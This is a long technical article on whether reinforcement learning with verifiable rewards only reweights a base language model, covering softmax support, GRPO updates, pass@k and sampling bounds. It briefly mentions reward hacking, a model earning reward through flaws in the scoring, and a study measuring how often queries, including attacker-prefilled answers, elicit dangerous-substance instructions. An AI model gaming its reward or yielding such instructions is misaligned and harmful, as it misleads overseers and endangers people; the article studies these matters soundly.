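# Support and probability mass in the debate over whether reinforcement learning only reweights language models

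## The claim that reinforcement learning only reweights a base model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. For example, the model writes many solutions to a mathematics question, the program marks each one right or wrong, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make solutions like the right ones more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the term to his group's work on the Tülu 3 models in the autumn of 2024 and credits DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, with making the method popular.

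RLVR trains an existing model, called the base model, and researchers disagree about what this training adds. Many hold that it only *reweights* behaviours that the base model would already produce occasionally. A behaviour here is a set of outputs that share a feature, such as reaching the right answer, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those outputs. The claim conflates whether the base model gives a behaviour any probability at all (support) with how much probability it gives (mass).

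### How a language model assigns probability to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

$$p(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

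where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and −10. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.000045, so the first token gets a probability of 73%, the second 27%, and the third between four and five in a million. That last figure is tiny but it isn't zero, because the exponential of a finite number never is.

To write a whole output, the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, computes a new distribution and draws again, until it draws a special token that ends the text. The chain rule of probability, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses to define language models, gives the probability of an output $y$ for a prompt $x$ as a product over its tokens:

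$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Researchers call the model, seen as a probability distribution over outputs, a *policy*. The base policy is $q$ and the trained policy is $\pi$. The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as tokens are added. Twenty tokens with a probability of one half each have a product of about one in a million, and so do six tokens with a probability of one tenth each.

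The scores originally come from pretraining, in which developers use a very large body of text (books, code, web forums) to adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whatever token actually comes next. Doing this well takes more than grammar. *The persona selection model*, an account by Anthropic researchers of what AI assistants are, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue accurately only if it has learned long multiplication. But pretraining rewards likely text, whether good or bad. A pretrained model that can write good code will often write poor code, because poor code is common in its training data. The reweighting claim is plausible because later training can draw out abilities the model already has.

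"Base model" means the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. It can be a purely pretrained model or one that developers have already fine-tuned on examples.

### One step of RLVR

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough detail to follow a real training step of R1-Zero using the actual numbers. The company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, with no fine-tuning in between.

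Each training step used 32 questions. For each question, the model sampled a group of 16 complete outputs, or rollouts, drawing tokens from its unmodified softmax probabilities. Outputs could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 later in training. A rule-based program checked each rollout. For mathematics, it compared the final answer, which the model had to put in a specified format, with the known answer. For programming, it ran the code against test cases. A correct rollout earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earned 0. DeepSeek added a separate reward for placing the reasoning and the answer between the right tags.

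The next operation compares each rollout with its own group. In DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an *advantage* of

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If one rollout out of sixteen is right, the mean reward is 0.0625, the right rollout gets an advantage of about +3.87, and each wrong one gets about −0.26. If eight are right, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a rare success counts for much more than a common one. If all sixteen are right or all sixteen are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *F-GRPO*, the group supplies no learning signal.

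Finally the optimiser updates the parameters. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and the policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to move them. For one prompt it is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of output $y$ fastest. The bracket in front of it sets the size and sign of the update, which raises the log-probability of outputs that did better than the baseline $b(x)$ and lowers it for those that did worse. Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average, and GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline. Because the log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, every token in a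 successful rollout gets credit, including those that didn't contribute to the answer.

The expectation in the formula is over outputs that the model produces. The optimiser estimates it from the step's 512 rollouts, so the update does not directly raise or lower the probability of an unsampled output. That probability can still change when the parameters the output shares with other outputs change.

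DeepSeek's full objective has two brakes on this process. The first is clipping, which removes the incentive to move a probability far from its value at the time of sampling within a single update. Clipping does not limit how far many updates can carry the model, and R1-Zero went through 10,400 of them. The second brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the base model. With the penalty, the quantity to maximise becomes

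$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q),\qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each output's probability. A larger β gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation, but many other papers use β for the coefficient on the penalty, so in those papers a larger β gives the penalty more weight.

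According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point and so prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through flaws in the scoring. However, the penalty often doesn't tie a trained model to its base. Some recent training recipes leave it out, as do the main experiments in *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026). DeepSeek kept it for R1-Zero with a coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty pulled towards a recent checkpoint rather than the original base.

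### Counting successes over repeated attempts

To find out what a base model could already do, researchers let it try many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With a success rate of 0.001 per attempt and $k$ = 1000, pass@k is about 63%. A thousand attempts produce one success on average, but more than a third of such batches contain none. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and a benchmark's pass@k score is the average over its questions.

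In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for using a large $k$ because average accuracy understates the ability of a model that fails a hard problem on its first few tries but would solve it on a later one. They concede that with an astronomically large $k$, even drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary would eventually produce a correct solution. A pass@k figure is therefore informative only if $k$ is stated and is practical to sample. In mathematics, a model may also guess the right number after faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read a subset of the solutions by hand.

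### What the claim says

R1-Zero's average pass@1 on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. DeepSeek said the training led to the emergence of advanced reasoning patterns, including self-reflection and verification. Yue and colleagues, however, compared RLVR-trained models with their base models at large $k$ and concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

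*Echo Chamber* (2025), which reports on small models trained from scratch on known mixtures of data, finds that reinforcement learning "amplifies a specific mode from the pretraining mixture while collapsing the others". *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of how token probabilities shift, uses the phrase "selection rather than invention". Lambert describes an elicitation theory of post-training (the training that follows pretraining), in which developers extract potential that the base model already has. The reinforcement learning for R1 used about 5% as much computation as its pretraining, and the share has been growing since. Lambert now expects the theory to hold only for lighter training recipes, and not for the compute-intensive models at the frontier. The Anthropic researchers have some sympathy with the elicitation view, but say that how true it is remains very poorly understood.

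If the claim is right, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and a developer could learn what a trained model might be able to do by sampling its base model often enough. The claim also matters for understanding a trained model's goals. Under *the persona selection model*, a trained assistant is a character that the network learned to simulate in pretraining, so the less reinforcement learning adds, the more of the assistant's conduct that character should explain.

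### Three readings and a running example

Suppose that on some prompt a base model produces a certain behaviour with a probability of one in a million, and that the automatic check gives this behaviour full reward. Suppose also that after training the behaviour appears in half of all outputs. Whether training only reweighted the base model depends largely on what "only reweights" rules out.

The claim that reinforcement learning only reweights a base model is true if it means that the trained model produces nothing outside the base model's exact support, the set of outputs with a probability greater than zero. But Wu and colleagues note that a softmax with finite scores and no blocked tokens gives positive probability to every finite output that the generation rules permit. On this reading, the claim is safe mainly because it excludes so little. It would hold whether a behaviour started at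 a probability of one in a million or one in $10^{100}$.

The claim may instead mean that training yields only what one could already have sampled from the base model. Yue and colleagues mean this when they stress that base models reach correct answers at a $k$ of 128 or 1024. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) also uses "support" this way, because no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. The verdict on the invented case then depends on how many samples a researcher draws, even when the models are the same. A researcher who draws 1,000 samples from the base model has a 0.1% chance of seeing the behaviour, so they will almost certainly miss it and may well report that training created something new. One who draws ten million will see it about ten times and report amplification. Qu observes that a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts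 and one that appears once in five both count as amplification, though the rarer one is much harder for a training run to find.

A third meaning of the claim is that training changes no probability by much. This is false for the behaviour as a whole, whose probability rose by a factor of 500,000. But the evidence people cite for small changes mostly concerns single tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a negligible change in log-probability on most tokens, and *Sparse but Critical* reports that training rarely promotes tokens that were very unlikely under the base model. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), however, one kind of training made an improbable opening token the model's most likely one.

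Small changes in token probabilities can make a behaviour much more probable, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose a one-in-a-million behaviour consists of six choices in a row, each with a probability of one tenth under the base model. Training that raises each probability to nine tenths brings the whole sequence to 53%. Each choice has become only nine times as probable, and each was a reasonable candidate from the start. If the behaviour instead depended on a single one-in-a-million token, that token's probability would have to rise by a factor of about half a million to reach the same 53%.

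## Whether a softmax model has a support in the exact sense

In symbols, the exact support of a policy $\pi$ on a prompt $x$ is

$$\text{supp}\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)=\{y:\pi(y\mid x)>0\}$$

The trained policy $\pi$ is absolutely continuous with respect to the base policy $q$, written $\pi\ll q$, if every output with zero probability under $q$ also has zero probability under $\pi$. This means that the support of $\pi$ lies inside the support of $q$. The KL penalty is finite only if this condition holds. If training gave some probability to an output that had none under $q$, the ratio inside the logarithm would have a zero denominator and the divergence would be infinite.

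If base models gave some outputs a probability of exactly zero, the reweighting claim would be precise. One could test it by checking whether a trained model ever produced one of those outputs.

### Finite scores leave no zeros

Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the highest and lowest scores at some position differ by $\Delta$. No exponential in the softmax is larger than that of the highest score, so the total is at most $V$ times that exponential, and even the least likely token has a probability of at least

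$$p(i)\ \ge\ \frac{e^{-\Delta}}{V}$$

With 100,000 tokens and a gap of 50, the bound is about $2\times10^{-27}$. The probability of a whole text is a finite product of positive token probabilities, so it is positive too. The exact support of a softmax model is therefore the set of all finite texts that the generation rules permit. This set doesn't depend on the parameters, so any two softmax models with the same vocabulary and rules, and with no blocked tokens, have the same exact support, however they were trained.

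Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, call this full support an important limitation of the softmax, since it prevents a model from representing a distribution with zeros. They give two ways around it. One is to allow a score of −∞, whose exponential is zero. The other is to replace the softmax, which remains the usual choice, with a function such as sparsemax. Sparsemax picks the probability distribution closest to the list of scores in squared distance. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and −10, it gives probabilities of exactly 1, 0 and 0.

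The same problem has come up outside reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) uses a language model to rule out candidate translators whose output has zero probability. Many language models give every string some probability, so this test would rule out no candidates, and the paper had to replace zero with a small positive threshold.

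### The support-preservation theorem of 2025

In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Wu and colleagues offered a theorem that RLVR can never carry a model outside the support of its base. The proof is an induction over training updates:

1. Training starts from the base model, so the two supports are equal at the start.
2. Suppose that at some point in training a particular correct output $y^*$ has a probability of exactly zero.
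3. Each update follows the gradient of an average over outputs drawn from the current policy. The policy never produces $y^*$, so $y^*$ contributes nothing to the gradient.
4. Therefore $y^*$ still has zero probability after the update.

Repeating the argument for every update gives $\text{supp}\,\pi\subseteq\text{supp}\,q$. A corollary turns this into a statement about pass@k. If a model's total probability of a correct output is positive, then pass@k tends to 1 as the number of independent samples grows without limit, and if that probability is zero, pass@k is always 0. A trained model that can solve a problem at all must have a base model that can solve it too, so

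$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\text{pass@}k_{\pi}(x)\ \le\ \lim_{k\to\infty}\text{pass@}k_{q}(x)$$

A softmax model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the theorem is true but its assumption never holds for the models under discussion. The corollary is also uninformative, because every problem with at least one permitted correct answer has a limit of 1 under both the base and trained models, which reduces the inequality to 1 ≤ 1. In the first version, a later proof in the same appendix contradicts the assumption by relying on softmax-based base models having full support.

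The argument has another gap, between the third step and the fourth. Even if $y^*$ contributes nothing to the gradient, its probability can change, because training on other outputs moves the parameters it depends on. This can happen in a small sparsemax model, which can have exact zeros. The model has two tokens, A and B, and two prompts, an easy one and a hard one. The score of B is a single parameter $b$, shared by both prompts, which starts at 0. The score of A is 0 on the easy prompt and 1.2 on the hard one. For two tokens, sparsemax gives B a probability of $(1-g)/2$, where $g$ is A's score minus B's, and exactly zero once $g$ reaches 1. So B starts at 50% on the easy prompt and at zero on the hard one. If training rewards B on the easy prompt and raises $b$ to 0.4, the gap on the hard prompt shrinks to 0.8 and B's probability there rises to 10%, even though the model had never produced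 B on that prompt. The theorem requires exact zeros and also requires that updates from other outputs can't change an output's probability, and a softmax neural network meets neither condition.

As of October 2026, the revised paper no longer contains the theorem or the corollary. Wu and colleagues now start from full support and define what a model can reach by a threshold above zero. Two traces of the old result remain in an appendix. First, when they derive the policy that reaches a given success rate with the smallest KL divergence from the base, they search only among policies with $\pi\ll q$. They therefore assume that the candidates preserve support, and no longer claim to derive this from how training works. Second, they remark that strict reweighting, in which each output's probability changes by a factor that depends only on its reward, leaves exact support unchanged, which is true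 of multiplication by any positive number.

The first version also argued that reweighting would typically push the trained model's pass@k below the base model's in the limit of large $k$. This cannot happen when both models give correct outputs some probability, because both pass@k values then approach 1. The revised appendix instead proves that strict reweighting with a right-or-wrong reward never lowers expected pass@k at any $k$. If trained models do score below their base models at large $k$, as some experiments find, something other than strict reweighting must be the cause.

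Other theoretical work now assumes full support. The standard setting in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) has a reference policy with full support and a softmax over whole responses.

### An untrained network has the same support

Imagine a network before any training, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an output distribution that is uniform at every position. Take a correct solution to some mathematics problem that is 100 tokens long, counting the token that ends it. Its probability is

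$$\left(10^{-5}\right)^{100}=10^{-500}$$

R1-Zero's entire training used about 5.3 million rollouts. Drawing that many samples from the uniform network would produce this solution fewer than $10^{-493}$ times on average. The solution is still in the network's exact support, as is every other text of permitted length.

If pretraining then raises the probability of each token of the solution to one half, the solution has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$, which is roughly $10^{470}$ times higher than before, but the exact support hasn't changed. In the weak sense, reweighting is any change from one distribution to another with the same exact support. Pretraining only reweights a random network in this sense, and so does every other kind of training that leaves the softmax and the vocabulary in place.

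The algebra is short. For any two softmax models with the same vocabulary and rules, define the density ratio

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

This ratio is finite and positive for every permitted output, and $\pi(y\mid x)=w(y)\,q(y\mid x)$ by construction. Each model is therefore a reweighting of the other, even if one is an untrained network and the other is the best model in the world. The claim that reinforcement learning only reweights excludes nothing unless it also restricts the ratio, for example by limiting its size or requiring that it depend only on the reward.

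A shared support also doesn't limit how far training can move a model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) assumes full support for all its models and proves that RLVR places no finite upper bound on how far a model's language can drift from human language. Informally, this is because the objective rewards only a correct final answer and leaves the language of the reasoning before it unconstrained. Under the same assumptions, drift does have a finite bound in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given texts. The theorem concerns what the RLVR objective allows and doesn't predict how much drift a normal training run will produce. It still provides a useful contrast with the 2025 theorem, because it allows unlimited drift among models that all have the same support.

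### Where real zeros come from

Probabilities of exactly zero do occur when people run language models. They come from the software around the network, and most have little to do with what the network has learned.

Truncated sampling is the most important source of exact zeros for the debate about RLVR. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens at each position, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales the remaining ones to sum to 1. Top-p sampling does the same, but keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods can remove ordinary tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continuing the words "My name". The model assigns "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every other continuation, including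 "was".

In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues evaluated models with top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6, which divides every score by 0.6 before the softmax and so favours the likelier tokens. Suppose that, at each of the six one-in-ten choices that make up the one-in-a-million behaviour, a single alternative token has the other 90% of the probability. The temperature lowers the one-in-ten token to about 2.5% and raises the alternative to 97.5%. Because the alternative alone now exceeds 95%, top-p removes the other token. The behaviour therefore has a probability of exactly zero under these settings, and no number of samples would find it.

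Suppose training then raises the probability of each of the six tokens to 0.9. The same truncation settings now remove the rival tokens, so the behaviour appears in every output. A researcher who used truncated sampling would see the behaviour go from impossible to certain, while its probability under the model's own distribution rose from one in a million to 53%. So the support of a *truncated* policy can grow during training, which the theorem was meant to rule out.

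Developers choose whether to truncate the distribution during training. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's training rollouts from the unmodified softmax, so evaluating that model with truncation would assign zero probability to tokens that could be sampled in training. If a developer truncates the rollouts, a removed token cannot be reinforced directly, but it can return if other parameter changes raise its probability enough to survive truncation.

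A token mask sets a token's score to −∞. Developers use masks to block tokens that should never appear or to force an output into a format such as valid code, and can apply them in training, evaluation or both. A permanent mask makes the conclusion of the 2025 theorem true, because no change in the network's own score for a token can override the mask. But the limit is then a rule in the software, and removing the mask gives the token a nonzero probability again.

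In both training and evaluation, a complete output longer than the length limit has zero probability. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit partway through training, the exact support grew enormously from one step to the next. This change of setting may have produced the clearest expansion of support in any published RLVR run.

The remaining source is rounding. A computer stores a 32-bit floating-point number with limited range, and the smallest positive value is $2^{-149}$, or about $1.4\times10^{-45}$. Anything below half of that rounds to zero. Software normally subtracts the highest score from all the others before taking exponentials, so a token's exponential becomes zero when its score lies more than

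$$150\ln 2\approx 104$$

below the highest. Some hardware also discards the least precise values near zero, those under $2^{-126}$, and the limit is then a gap of about 87.

This rounding, called underflow, can affect sampling in both training and evaluation. It needn't affect the update, because the optimiser uses log-probabilities, which software can compute from the scores without first computing the tiny probability. A token whose score is 120 below the top score has a log-probability of about −120, which a 32-bit number can represent. The zeros also make no practical difference to what a model produces. R1-Zero's training could have included at most about $3.5\times10^{11}$ sampled tokens, even if every rollout ran to the longer limit, so a token with a probability below $10^{-45}$ would almost certainly never have appeared, with or without rounding.

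### Reading the model as a smoothed distribution

The best way to keep the exact definition of support is to apply it to the distribution that the training text comes from. On this view, that distribution gives some text zero probability, and the model replaces those zeros with positive probabilities. Hewitt and colleagues developed this idea to explain why truncated sampling improves generated text.

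They start from the pretraining loss. If a token turns up to which the model gave probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A model that cannot tell exactly which tokens are impossible does better by giving every token a little probability. They therefore write the model's next-token distribution as a mixture:

$$P_\theta=\lambda P^*+(1-\lambda)\,Q$$

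Here $P^*$ is the true distribution, which may have zeros, $Q$ is a nearly uniform smoothing distribution, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Top-k and top-p sampling are then rough attempts to find the support of $P^*$ and remove the smoothing.

The idea has a precedent in older models, where the zeros are known. A five-gram model predicts each word by counting which words followed the same four words in its training text. Most counts are zero, and developers smooth them. Hewitt and colleagues sampled from a five-gram model with uniform smoothing. The output became nonsense as soon as the model drew a word from outside the original support, because the resulting context had never appeared in the training text and only the smoothing determined the next word.

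Applied to RLVR, this view gives the reweighting claim some content. The claim would be that every token in a trained model's output lies in the support of $P^*$ for the base model. That could be false. It would also separate cases that total probability lumps together. Under the mixture, a token outside the true support can get probability only from $Q$, which keeps it below a small bound. With $\lambda$ at 0.8 or more, a uniform $Q$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is

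$$\frac{1-0.8}{50{,}000}=4\times10^{-6}$$

Each token of the six-choice behaviour has a probability far above the bound, so that behaviour lies inside the true support. If a behaviour depends on a single one-in-a-million token, that token's probability is below the bound and may come entirely from smoothing.

To use this as a measurement, a researcher would first need to know how much smoothing the model contains, which can't be determined from its output. The probabilities in the three-token softmax, about 73%, 27% and 4.5 in a million, fit a true distribution that gives the third token zero, mixed with about 0.0014% uniform smoothing. They fit equally well a true distribution that contains all three tokens, with no smoothing. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothing distribution is unobserved. A plausible guess was enough for their purpose, which was to produce better text,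 but it isn't enough to show that some behaviour was absent from the base model.

It would also need a definition of $P^*$ that covers cases nobody has seen. $P^*$ is the true distribution behind the training text, but most long contexts occur in that text once or never. It isn't obvious whether a proof that no one has yet written has positive probability under $P^*$, and people who argue about new abilities care about this kind of case.

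Even if the smoothing has a weight of one in ten thousand at each position, an output of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one token drawn from it. A rule that every token must lie in the true support could then exclude much of the base model's own output. A workable rule would have to distinguish stray tokens from those the behaviour depends on.

Finally, the available tests can show that a token is in the true support, but not that it is outside it. A token above the bound must be in the support, but a token below it may or may not be, because a true probability can be arbitrarily small. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) offers a finer test, based on the fact that a model's output layer can express only some of the possible distributions over its vocabulary. The test considers every true distribution for which the model's actual output would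 be the best available approximation. If none of them gives a token zero probability, the token must be in the true support. This assumes that the model has found the best approximation. Both tests could show that a token which training made common was already in the base model's true support, but neither could show that it wasn't.

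## Effective support, or what can be sampled within a budget

Suppose two base models are identical except that one produces some behaviour with probability $p$ and the other never does, with its other probabilities scaled up slightly so that they still sum to one. A researcher who draws $n$ samples from each can tell the models apart only if the behaviour appears, which has a probability of at most $np$. With $p=10^{-10}$ and $n$ = 5.3 million, the number of rollouts in R1-Zero's entire training, this upper bound is about one in two thousand.

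The same reasoning applies to training, because the optimiser receives rewards only for outputs it has sampled. Unless updates from other outputs first make the behaviour more likely, training will almost certainly proceed the same way from either model. The best argument for replacing exact support with a threshold is that someone who draws $n$ samples will almost certainly not see a behaviour whose probability is far below $1/n$, whether or not that probability is exactly zero. A model's *effective support* is what it produces often enough to be seen within a stated sampling budget.

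### Three definitions

In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues put the threshold on single outputs. If $\mathcal{C}_x$ is the set of correct outputs for a prompt $x$, the effective support of the base model is

$$\text{supp}_\epsilon(q)=\{y\in\mathcal{C}_x : q(y\mid x)>\epsilon\}$$

with $\epsilon$ at a value such as $10^{-4}$. Training expands this support if it lifts some correct output above $\epsilon$, and shrinks it if some correct output drops below.

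The revised paper puts the threshold on questions. It adds up the probability of every output that passes the check and counts a question as accessible if the total is large enough:

$$A_\epsilon(q)=\{x : q(\mathcal{C}_x\mid x)>\epsilon\}$$

The total depends on the checker and on the decoding method, so both have to stay fixed.

Qu ties effective support to a budget instead of a number. A base model has effective support for a problem if its successes are common enough to be "recoverable under a feasible sampling and exploration budget". In practice, Qu would estimate pass@k at the largest feasible $k$ and compare it with a cutoff chosen before training. The cutoff should reflect how many rollouts the training run will use and how it samples them.

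Reweighting never changes exact support, but it can greatly expand effective support. A behaviour whose probability rises from one in a million to one half crosses every threshold in between. Wu and colleagues now make this point themselves, showing that with untruncated sampling, strict reweighting by a right-or-wrong reward never removes a question from the accessible set and may add some, whatever the value of $\epsilon$.

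### Why a single output is the wrong unit

One of the base models that Wu and colleagues tested has 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it on outputs from R1. Its answers on five mathematics benchmarks averaged 10,422 tokens, and the average entropy of its next-token distribution was 0.44 nats. Entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over tokens drawn from a distribution, so the log-probability of a typical answer is roughly

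$$-0.44\times 10{,}422\approx-4{,}600$$

This corresponds to a probability of $e^{-4600}$, or about one in $10^{2000}$.

The estimate is crude because it multiplies two averages and because the answers came from truncated sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likelier tokens. For some of the problems, the first version of the paper gives a more direct figure, the perplexity of the model's own solutions, which is the exponential of the average $-\log p$ per token. The values range from 1.30 to 1.47, or 0.26 to 0.39 nats per token. Even at 0.26 nats per token, a 10,000-token answer has a probability of $e^{-2600}$.

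At 0.44 nats per token, an output's probability drops below $10^{-4}$ after 21 tokens, so a threshold on the probability of single outputs excludes nearly every long answer. The same is true for the trained model, whose answers averaged 6,479 tokens at 0.52 nats per token. On problems that need long answers, both models have an almost empty effective support under this definition, so training can hardly expand or shrink it. Even a model that was right every time could have an empty effective support if its correct answers were long and varied.

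The argument for a threshold doesn't apply to single outputs either. Nearly every long answer the model produces, including those that training reinforces, has a probability on the order of $e^{-4600}$. Nobody will ever draw a particular answer that improbable if it is specified in advance, but training only needs to draw any member of a set of good answers.

Wu and colleagues were already counting sets in their first experiments. Their AIME 2024 results sort 30 items by which model found them, and the exam has 30 questions. The revised definition removes the mismatch between the original definition, which was about outputs, and the measurements, which were about questions.

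Whether a behaviour is in the effective support also depends on how the set of outputs is chosen. Suppose a base model solves a geometry question with coordinates 20% of the time and with a short classical proof once in a million attempts, and after training it gives the classical proof half the time. If the set includes every correct solution, it was in the effective support before training and remains there, but if it includes only classical proofs, training has brought it into the effective support. For correctness, an automatic checker determines which outputs belong to the set. For a behaviour such as noticing one's own mistakes, a researcher has to define what counts, and a narrower definition gives a lower probability.

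In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured in three ways how likely a query was to get a model to give instructions for making a dangerous substance. The first measure was the probability of one specific sentence containing the instructions. It took the least compute, a single pass through the network, but may not reflect how often the model gives useful instructions in any wording. The second was the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This gives higher figures, but it corresponds to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer. The third was how often sampled outputs contained the key word anywhere, which was closest to what they wanted to know but took the most compute.

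Researchers can compute the probability of a single output exactly, however small, but it means little. The probability of a set of outputs is far more informative, but they usually have to estimate it by sampling.

### What zero successes can show

Let $s$ be the probability that one sampled output passes the check. If the samples are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-s)^n$. After $n$ failures, the upper confidence bound on $s$ is the value $u$ at which a run of failures this long would have had only a small probability $\alpha$. Solving $(1-u)^n=\alpha$ gives

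$$u=1-\alpha^{1/n}\ \le\ \frac{-\ln\alpha}{n}$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the bound is close to $3/n$.

| Samples, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success probability |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Wu and colleagues drew 8,192 samples per mathematics question, for which the bound is about $3.7\times10^{-4}$. All 8,192 samples will fail 100% of the time if the true success probability is zero, 99% of the time if it is $10^{-6}$, and 44% of the time if it is $10^{-4}$, so a researcher who sees only failures can't tell these cases apart. Showing that a question falls below the suggested threshold of $10^{-4}$ would take about 30,000 failures in a row. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour, a researcher would need about 3 million samples for a single question,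 which is more than half the number of rollouts in all of R1-Zero's training.

Comparisons before and after training are noisy for the same reason. If a question has a success probability of $10^{-4}$ under both models and each is sampled 8,192 times, there is a 25% chance that only the trained model solves it, which would look like an expansion, and the same chance that only the base model does, which would look like a loss. The bound also applies to only one question at a time. Among 500 questions whose success probability is exactly $3.7\times10^{-4}$, about 25 would show no success. A bound that holds for all 500 together with 95% confidence is three times as high, at about $1.1\times10^{-3}$.

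The sampling budget can also change the result for a whole task. Wu and colleagues first listed the dice task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles, as one of the rare cases where RLVR expanded effective support. Their revised paper lists it among the tasks where training preserved support. According to its figures, the base model solved 48% of the dice problems within 1,024 samples, 86% within 4,096 and all of them within 8,192, so a researcher who stopped at 1,024 would have seen an expansion.

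### Guesses, settings and one success in 100,000

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would be right once in a thousand attempts, which is above a threshold of $10^{-4}$, and with 8,192 attempts per question it would almost certainly produce a correct answer to every problem. A larger sampling budget therefore picks up more lucky guesses as well as more rare solutions. If a model guesses right once in 1,000 attempts and solves the problem properly once in 10,000, only one in eleven of its accepted outputs contains a real solution.

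For this reason, Qu recommends reading a random sample of the successful outputs, as Yue and colleagues did, and reporting how many are false. A researcher who lowers $\epsilon$ below the rate of false successes learns about the checker and the range of possible answers, but little about the model's reasoning.

Temperature affects how often a behaviour is sampled even when nobody truncates the distribution. If each of the six one-in-ten choices again has a single alternative, the behaviour's probability drops from one in a million to about $2.5\times10^{-10}$ at a temperature of 0.6, and rises to about $4.4\times10^{-5}$ at 1.5. To see the behaviour with 95% probability, a researcher would need about 12 billion samples from the same network at the lower temperature and 68,000 at the higher one. Raising the temperature further eventually stops helping, because a long answer picks up more stray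 tokens that can ruin it.

A prompt can have a larger effect than temperature. If a hint settles three of the six choices, the probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and a prompt that contains the answer could raise it to nearly 1. Whether the behaviour then counts as part of the base model's effective support depends on the purpose. If the aim is to learn what users could get out of the model, it should count, provided that users could plausibly write the hint. If the aim is to predict a training run, it should count only if the training prompts contain the hint. Formatting can also make a model appear to lack an ability. Wu and colleagues applied extra processing to Reasoning Gym answers because the base and trained models formatted them differently.

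The choice of problems matters as well. In one of Qu's experiments, a small model solved none of 150 held-out problems in 64 attempts each, yet reinforcement learning then improved it. Before training, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts, according to the training logs. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 5 in 100,000, and at that rate all 9,600 held-out attempts would probably fail.

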